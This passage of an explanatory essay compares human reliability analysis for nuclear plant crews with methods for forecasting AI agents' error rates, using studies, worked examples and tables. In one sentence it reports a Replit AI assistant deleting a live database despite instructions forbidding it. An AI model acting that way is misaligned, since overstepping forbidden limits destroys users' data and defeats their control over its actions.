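NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) reports that HRA is often criticized for inconsistency among practitioners and for methods that make different assumptions. The Halden study could not separate the two because nearly every method had only one team. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in which two teams applied each of four methods and a ninth team used a hybrid. The teams could visit the American plant and interview its training staff. Four crews then worked through the accidents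 on the plant's simulator.

| Difficulty of the action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Very difficult | 4 of 4 |
| Difficult | 3 of 4 |
| Fairly difficult to difficult | 0 of 4 |
| Easy | 0 of 3 |

Most predictions followed this order, apart from some disagreement about the two hardest actions. That is encouraging, because a team that guessed would get the complete order right only one time in 24. But many teams again underestimated how likely the hardest action was to fail. The crews made too few attempts to show how accurate the other estimates were. Four failures in four attempts are consistent with a failure probability as low as 47%, and no failures in three attempts are consistent with a probability as high as 63%.

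For most actions, the error probabilities from teams that used the same method differed by a factor of ten or less. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other methods. All the teams recognised which action was easiest, but their probabilities for it varied considerably. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts do not agree on a baseline error rate for good conditions.

Much of the variation came from decisions that the methods leave to the analyst, such as how finely to divide a task, how much time to allow for each step and whether to give credit for recovery. Analysts who understood the accident better did not always produce better estimates. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, compare analysts to essay graders, who may have the same opinion of an essay and still give it different grades.

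### Does an action have an error probability of its own?

Some critics think HRA has a more basic problem than poor data. In *Human Reliability Analysis: Where Shouldst Thou Turn?* (1990), Ed Dougherty argued that HRA treated operators too much like components and neglected the situations in which they act. Erik Hollnagel developed this objection in *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (1998), arguing that an action has no error probability apart from its context. Analysts using Hollnagel's method, CREAM, therefore start by judging how much control the context leaves people over what they do. The failure probability is between 10% and 100% when control is "scrambled", and at most 1% when it is "strategic".

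The tube rupture shows the force of the objection. Suppose crews fail to find the leaking generator 50% of the time when the indicators are faulty and 0.1% of the time otherwise, and that the indicators are faulty in 1% of accidents. The average failure probability is

0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.6%

The 0.6% risk is an average that no crew actually faces. It is still the right number for predicting how many accidents will go badly, but only if the analyst knows how common faulty indicators are. It also doesn't show that more than 80% of the failures come from 1% of the accidents.

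Dougherty called for a second generation of methods that would take context seriously, and the Halden study included several. Analysts using these methods described how a crew might go wrong, and their descriptions often matched what crews did. The critics were therefore right that context matters, but the newer methods' probabilities were not necessarily closer to the results than those of older methods.

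Practitioners have two replies. The first is that even a rough analysis reveals weak points, such as a reading that can be wrong without the crew noticing. But finding weak points doesn't tell someone whether a procedure will succeed 55% or 94% of the time.

The other reply is that the data are improving. Kelly and Boring date the first data bank of human error rates to 1962. More recently, American regulators set up SACADA, a database of operators' performance in simulator training, and Korean researchers created a similar one, HuREX. These databases can record the conditions in which each error occurred, which partly answers Hollnagel. But in 2025, Xiao and colleagues still listed scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

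### Measuring agents instead of crews

An engineer can collect far more data on an AI agent than on nuclear crews. If the agent converts 3,000 sets of dates without an error, its error rate under those test conditions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing the same for crews would take 3,000 trials of a single action. The crews would also remember earlier trials, unlike an agent whose history is reset.

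A language model often produces different outputs from the same input, so it can have an error probability on a given task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and found that none was highly consistent. They turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words where the model allowed it. Even then, small rounding differences can change the output, for example when a server is handling other requests at the same time.

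The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 problems that require web browsing and handling files, and from τ-bench's simulated airline service desk. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. When an answer key is wrong, a correct action counts as an error no matter how many times the task is run.

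Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging

(2p − 1)²

over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. Smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. Another possible reason is that the measure treats success and failure alike. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time. A forecaster should therefore ask for p itself.

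Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so it is not an error rate.

### Do perturbations work as performance shaping factors?

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered formats, such as how a tool writes dates. These changes resemble performance shaping factors like unclear procedures and faulty equipment. Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well. Rewording mattered more, and its effect varied substantially between models. A handbook for agents therefore could not give a single multiplier for unfamiliar wording, the way THERP's handbook does for stress.

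The robustness score is also a different kind of number. It divides the success rate under the changed conditions by the ordinary success rate, and counts any improvement as 1. THERP and SPAR-H multiply the error rate instead. The same robustness score of 0.95 can correspond to very different multipliers:

| Ordinary success rate | Success rate after the change | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
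| 60% | 57% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 85.5% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 94% | 6 |

Which kind of number is more useful depends on how the change causes harm. If the agent might misunderstand an awkward instruction once, at the start, the wording acts like an extra step in a series system. If that step is 95% accurate, the migration's success rate falls from 55% to 52%. If the wording instead doubles the error rate at each of the 60 steps, the success rate falls to 30%.

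On GAIA, robustness did not vary systematically with task difficulty. This fits slightly better with awkward wording acting like an extra step than with it multiplying the error rate of every step by a constant, but the results are for whole tasks and cannot settle the question. An engineer could test this by using the same awkward wording on migrations of different lengths. The robustness score will stay about the same if the wording acts like an extra step, but will fall as the migrations get longer if it makes every step riskier.

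Rabanser and colleagues compared each kind of change separately with ordinary conditions, so their scores do not show whether unfamiliar wording and failing tools together do more harm than multiplying their separate effects would predict.

### Sampling the conditions of use

Hollnagel's objection applies to agents too, since an error rate measured with one wording may not hold for another. But an engineer can sample contexts in ways that nuclear analysts cannot. Suppose the error rate at one step averages 1% across wordings, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Testing a single wording 10,000 times measures its error rate to within about 0.1 points, but that rate will typically be about one point away from the average. Testing 100 wordings 100 times each takes the same number of runs and measures the average to within about 0.14 points.

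This works only if the sample resembles real use, and nobody can sample conditions they haven't thought of. Rabanser and colleagues describe an AI assistant from the software company Replit that had seemed capable in internal tests but deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Running those tests a thousand more times might not have revealed the problem.

The rates also go out of date. *Evaluation and Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2017) reports concern about the age of the data behind HRA methods, more than 30 years after HEART's publication. For language models, this can happen within a few months. The newest OpenAI model that Rabanser and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5, and the company has since released GPT-6 Astra. An engineer can't scale down all the old rates by the same factor, because different aspects of performance improve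 at different speeds. Rerunning the tests on each new model is better.

Testing all 60 steps of the migration 3,000 times would take 180,000 runs for each model. An engineer could start with 100 runs of each step, which would almost certainly expose any step with an error rate of 5% or more, and then use most of the remaining runs on the steps that could do the most damage. Experienced analysts can help choose those steps, since they are best at ranking. But they should see the results of the first round before choosing, because a model may fail at something people find easy, such as copying out a row of checkers.

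## Forecasting a long procedure: a worked example and the choice of curve

An engineer has tested all 60 steps of the database migration, each from a correct starting point, and found an average step accuracy of 99%. The table shows the forecast under the product rule, then with each of three assumptions changed separately, and finally with all three changed together. The last column repeats the calculation for a migration ten times as long.

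| Assumption | 60 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 55% | 0.2% |
| Moderate THERP dependence (d = 1/7) | 60% | 0.6% |
| The agent repairs half of its errors | 74% | 5% |
| Step accuracy is 99.8% in half the migrations and 98.2% in the other half | 61% | 15% |
| All three changes | 79% | 30% |

Moderate dependence raises accuracy after a correct step from 99% to 99.14%, so the 60-step forecast is 0.99 × 0.9914^59. Repairing half of the errors leaves an uncaught error in 0.5% of steps, so the forecast is 0.995^60. When difficulty varies, the agent is forecast to complete 89% of the easy migrations and 34% of the hard ones. For the combined forecast, the engineer halves both error rates and applies THERP's rule to the remaining errors, which gives 95% for the easy migrations and 63% for the hard ones.

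Recovery changes the 60-step forecast most. It adds 19 points by itself, and leaving it out of the combined forecast lowers that forecast from 79% to 65%. Leaving out dependence lowers it only to 76%, and leaving out the differences in difficulty lowers it only to 77%. At 600 steps, the differences in difficulty matter most, because the hard migrations almost never succeed and the forecast depends on how good the agent is at the easy ones. Leaving out those differences lowers the combined forecast from 30% to 8%.

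An error in the estimated step accuracy could matter more than any of these corrections. If the true step accuracy is 98%, the plain product falls from 55% to 30%.

### What the engineer has to measure

Each line of the forecast needs its own data:

- **Plain product:** the accuracy of every step from a correct starting point, under realistic conditions.
- **Dependence:** the accuracy of each step in full runs that have been correct so far, compared with its accuracy alone.
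- **Recovery:** the share of the agent's own errors that it repairs before they do permanent damage, counted separately for visible and silent errors.
- **Difficulty:** the success rate on each of many databases, with several runs per database.

The engineer can easily count the same effect twice. If the agent could rerun a failed command during the step tests, the 99% already includes some recovery. If the engineer estimates d from logs that mix easy and hard databases, part of d reflects the difference in difficulty. If the only dependence is that one error leads to others, the engineer should leave the 55% unchanged.

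### From one length to another

An engineer who has tested migrations of only one length needs a curve to forecast the success rate at other lengths. If 55% of 60-step migrations succeed, a constant hazard predicts that 0.2% of 600-step migrations will. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6, a typical value in the fits to METR's data, predicts 9%. METR's own curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which makes it log-logistic in length, and it predicts 11% if its slope is 1. With that slope, the odds of success halve each time the length doubles.

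The curves also disagree about short tasks, which matters to anyone who needs high reliability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by Alexander Barry, gives the log-logistic horizon for any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope. For a Weibull curve, the corresponding formula is

h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

The table applies these formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

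| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 1 | Log-logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 67 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 36 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The last column is realistic for at least one model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of about 70 minutes imply a slope of about 0.6. The curves probably mean little for the entries below one second, because people can hardly do any task that quickly.

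Ord reports that, when fitted to the same data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Testing on more short tasks would reduce this uncertainty. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the Weibull curve in the table predicts failure on 4.3% of six-minute tasks, compared with 1.0% for the log-logistic curve with slope 1 and 0.7% for a constant hazard. On 300 different six-minute tasks, which is more tasks than METR has in its whole suite, the expected numbers of failures would be about 13, three and two. That would probably be enough to distinguish the Weibull curve from the other two, but not to tell those two apart.

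Unless the hazard is constant, the success rate that one of these curves gives for separate short tasks can't be used as a step accuracy, because it differs from the success rate for pieces of a long task. For example, a ten-hour job contains 100 six-minute pieces, and the log-logistic curve with slope 1 gives 99.0% success on six-minute tasks. Multiplying these rates gives 0.99^100, or 37%, but the same curve gives 50% for the ten-hour job. With the Weibull curve, the product is only about 1%.

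### How modelling choices move METR's horizons

The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there can make the fitted slope much shallower. For a strong model, this raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To show the effect, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

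Barry also tried about ten other ways to fit the success rates, including the Weibull curve, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, and a simple rolling average. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best. The Weibull curve did about as well as the ordinary logistic, so this test does not show which curve's 99% horizon is more accurate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. A forecaster with little data on a new agent should probably use the slope fitted to other models.

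Other choices matter too:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Correcting for random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anything from 0% to 60% lower is possible |
| Capping all human times at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting an earlier mistake in METR's fitting method | Up to 20% lower for recent models |

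Correcting for random errors in human times also brought the curves closer together. It lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes with the ordinary logistic, 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared slope, and 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull. METR adds that different conventions for timing people could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, partly because top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hired.

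For a forecast at 99% reliability, the slope matters more than any of these. Doubling the 50% horizon doubles the 99% horizon, but lowering the slope from 1 to 0.6 divides the 99% horizon by about 21.

Forecasts for future models need a second curve that describes how horizons grow over time. Moss fitted several growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

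### Fitting a Markov chain to agent logs

A success rate leaves out what happened during the runs. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le propose a method that also uses the logs. They describe each logged step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. A clustering program then groups similar steps into states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying.

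The next job is counting. If the agent is in state i on c_i occasions, and moves from there to state j on c_ij of them, the estimated probability of that move is

(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2)

where m is the number of states and the 2 stands for the two ways a run can end, success and failure. Adding 1 to each count keeps the probability of a rare move from being zero just because it has not happened yet.

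In this invented example, the agent is always either working or repairing an error:

| Current state | Next: working | Next: repairing | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 90% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Repairing | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

The moves between the two states form a matrix Q. The fundamental matrix is

N = (I − Q)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the average number of steps that a run spends in one state, given where it started. Here a run that starts in the working state spends 17.5 steps working and 1.25 steps repairing. Since 4% of working steps end in success, the chance of success is 17.5 × 0.04, or 70%. To find the chance of success within d steps, the engineer uses (I − Q^d)N in place of N.

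The engineer can also estimate the effect of a change before testing it. If a better repair tool halved the failure rate of repairing steps to 5%, and the runs that no longer failed returned from repair to ordinary work, the chance of success would rise to about 75%. Tran-Truong and Le recommend such calculations for deciding which changes are worth a new test.

All this assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Tran-Truong and Le therefore accept a fitted chain only if it passes two tests. The first, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the lengths of successful runs with those the chain predicts. The second uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, to check whether a chain based on the last two states would describe the logs better. Both tests are necessary. In 15 simulated sets of runs that did depend on the last two states, the timing test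 detected no problem, while the second test rejected the simple chain every time.

Even so, the second test covers only one extra earlier step, so it could easily miss a wrong column name that is introduced at step 12 and causes a problem at step 40.

To check the whole procedure, Tran-Truong and Le simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted the other half. At every step count up to 50, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded was within 5.3 percentage points of the actual share. With 200 runs in each half, chance alone could produce errors of about that size. The simulated runs came from Markov chains, so the result shows that the procedure can recover a chain when there is one, but Tran-Truong and Le say it does not prove that real agents behave like Markov chains. They have not yet applied the same test to raw runs from benchmarks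 such as τ-bench.

The method also estimates something different from what METR estimates. In the chain, success becomes more likely as d grows, because the agent has more steps in which to finish the same kind of task. In the example above, the agent's chance of finishing on the next step is the same after five working steps as after 50. To forecast a longer migration, the engineer would need states that represent how much work remains.

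### Carrying uncertain success rates into a forecast

The forecasts so far treat the measured accuracy as exact. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present HIP-LLM, a method that carries the uncertainty in that measurement through to the result. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failure.

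The analyst starts with a Bayesian prior, which describes how plausible each possible success rate θ is before the test, and updates it with the test results. The forecast is the average of θ^n, weighted by how plausible each θ is after the update. Because the choice of prior is debatable, HIP-LLM uses a range of priors and reports the lowest and highest results.

A simplified version shows why the size of the test matters. Two analysts forecast the chance of 60 successes in a row. One starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible. The other starts with an optimistic prior equivalent to 99 successes and one failure.

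| Test result | All rates equally plausible | Optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 99 successes in 100 | 39% | 59% |
| 990 successes in 1,000 | 53% | 56% |

The observed success rate is 99% in both rows, so the plain product would give 55% for each. The analysts still disagree by 20 points after 100 tests, because one failure in 100 is consistent with a much higher failure rate, but they nearly agree after 1,000 tests.

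HIP-LLM also uses an operational profile, which states how often each kind of task will come up in use. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 26% if 10% of future questions resemble the harder test, and about 0.5% if 90% do. A benchmark average could badly mislead a company whose work differs from the benchmark. The method also uses results for one kind of task to help estimate success on related kinds, which is useful when some have few test results.

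In experiments with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimated an 80% to 87% chance of success on the next task. The chance of a run without failures dropped sharply as the number of tasks increased. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates of that chance was widest at around six tasks and then narrowed. It narrowed because every plausible success rate gives a very low chance of a long run without failures, not because the analyst knows the success rate any better.

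HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose later tasks depend on earlier ones. The method is therefore unsuitable for the 60 linked steps of one migration, but it could forecast how many separate migrations in a row will succeed, using an operational profile that describes the mix of databases.

### How little a clean test record proves

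At high reliability, a short test usually produces no failures at all. If a step has a true error rate of 0.1%, an engineer who runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no errors. The engineer still needs an upper limit on the error rate, and can find one by asking which rate q would make such a clean record unlikely. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives, for small q,

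q ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For 100 clean runs, the bound is 3%. If every step of the migration had that error rate, 16% of migrations would be free of errors. An agent with a perfect record in 100 step tests could therefore still fail at most migrations.

For at least 90% of migrations to be free of errors, the error rate per step must be no more than about 0.18%. If all steps are equally reliable, the engineer needs about 1,700 step tests without an error to show this with 95% confidence. About 30 complete migrations without a failure would also be enough. Those contain 1,800 steps, so the amount of work is similar, but complete runs include the effects of dependence and recovery. Step tests are more useful for finding which step to fix, and the engineer can reuse their results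 for other procedures.

The 30 migrations should use 30 different databases that resemble those the company will need to move, because 30 successes on one database would show only that the agent is reliable on that database.
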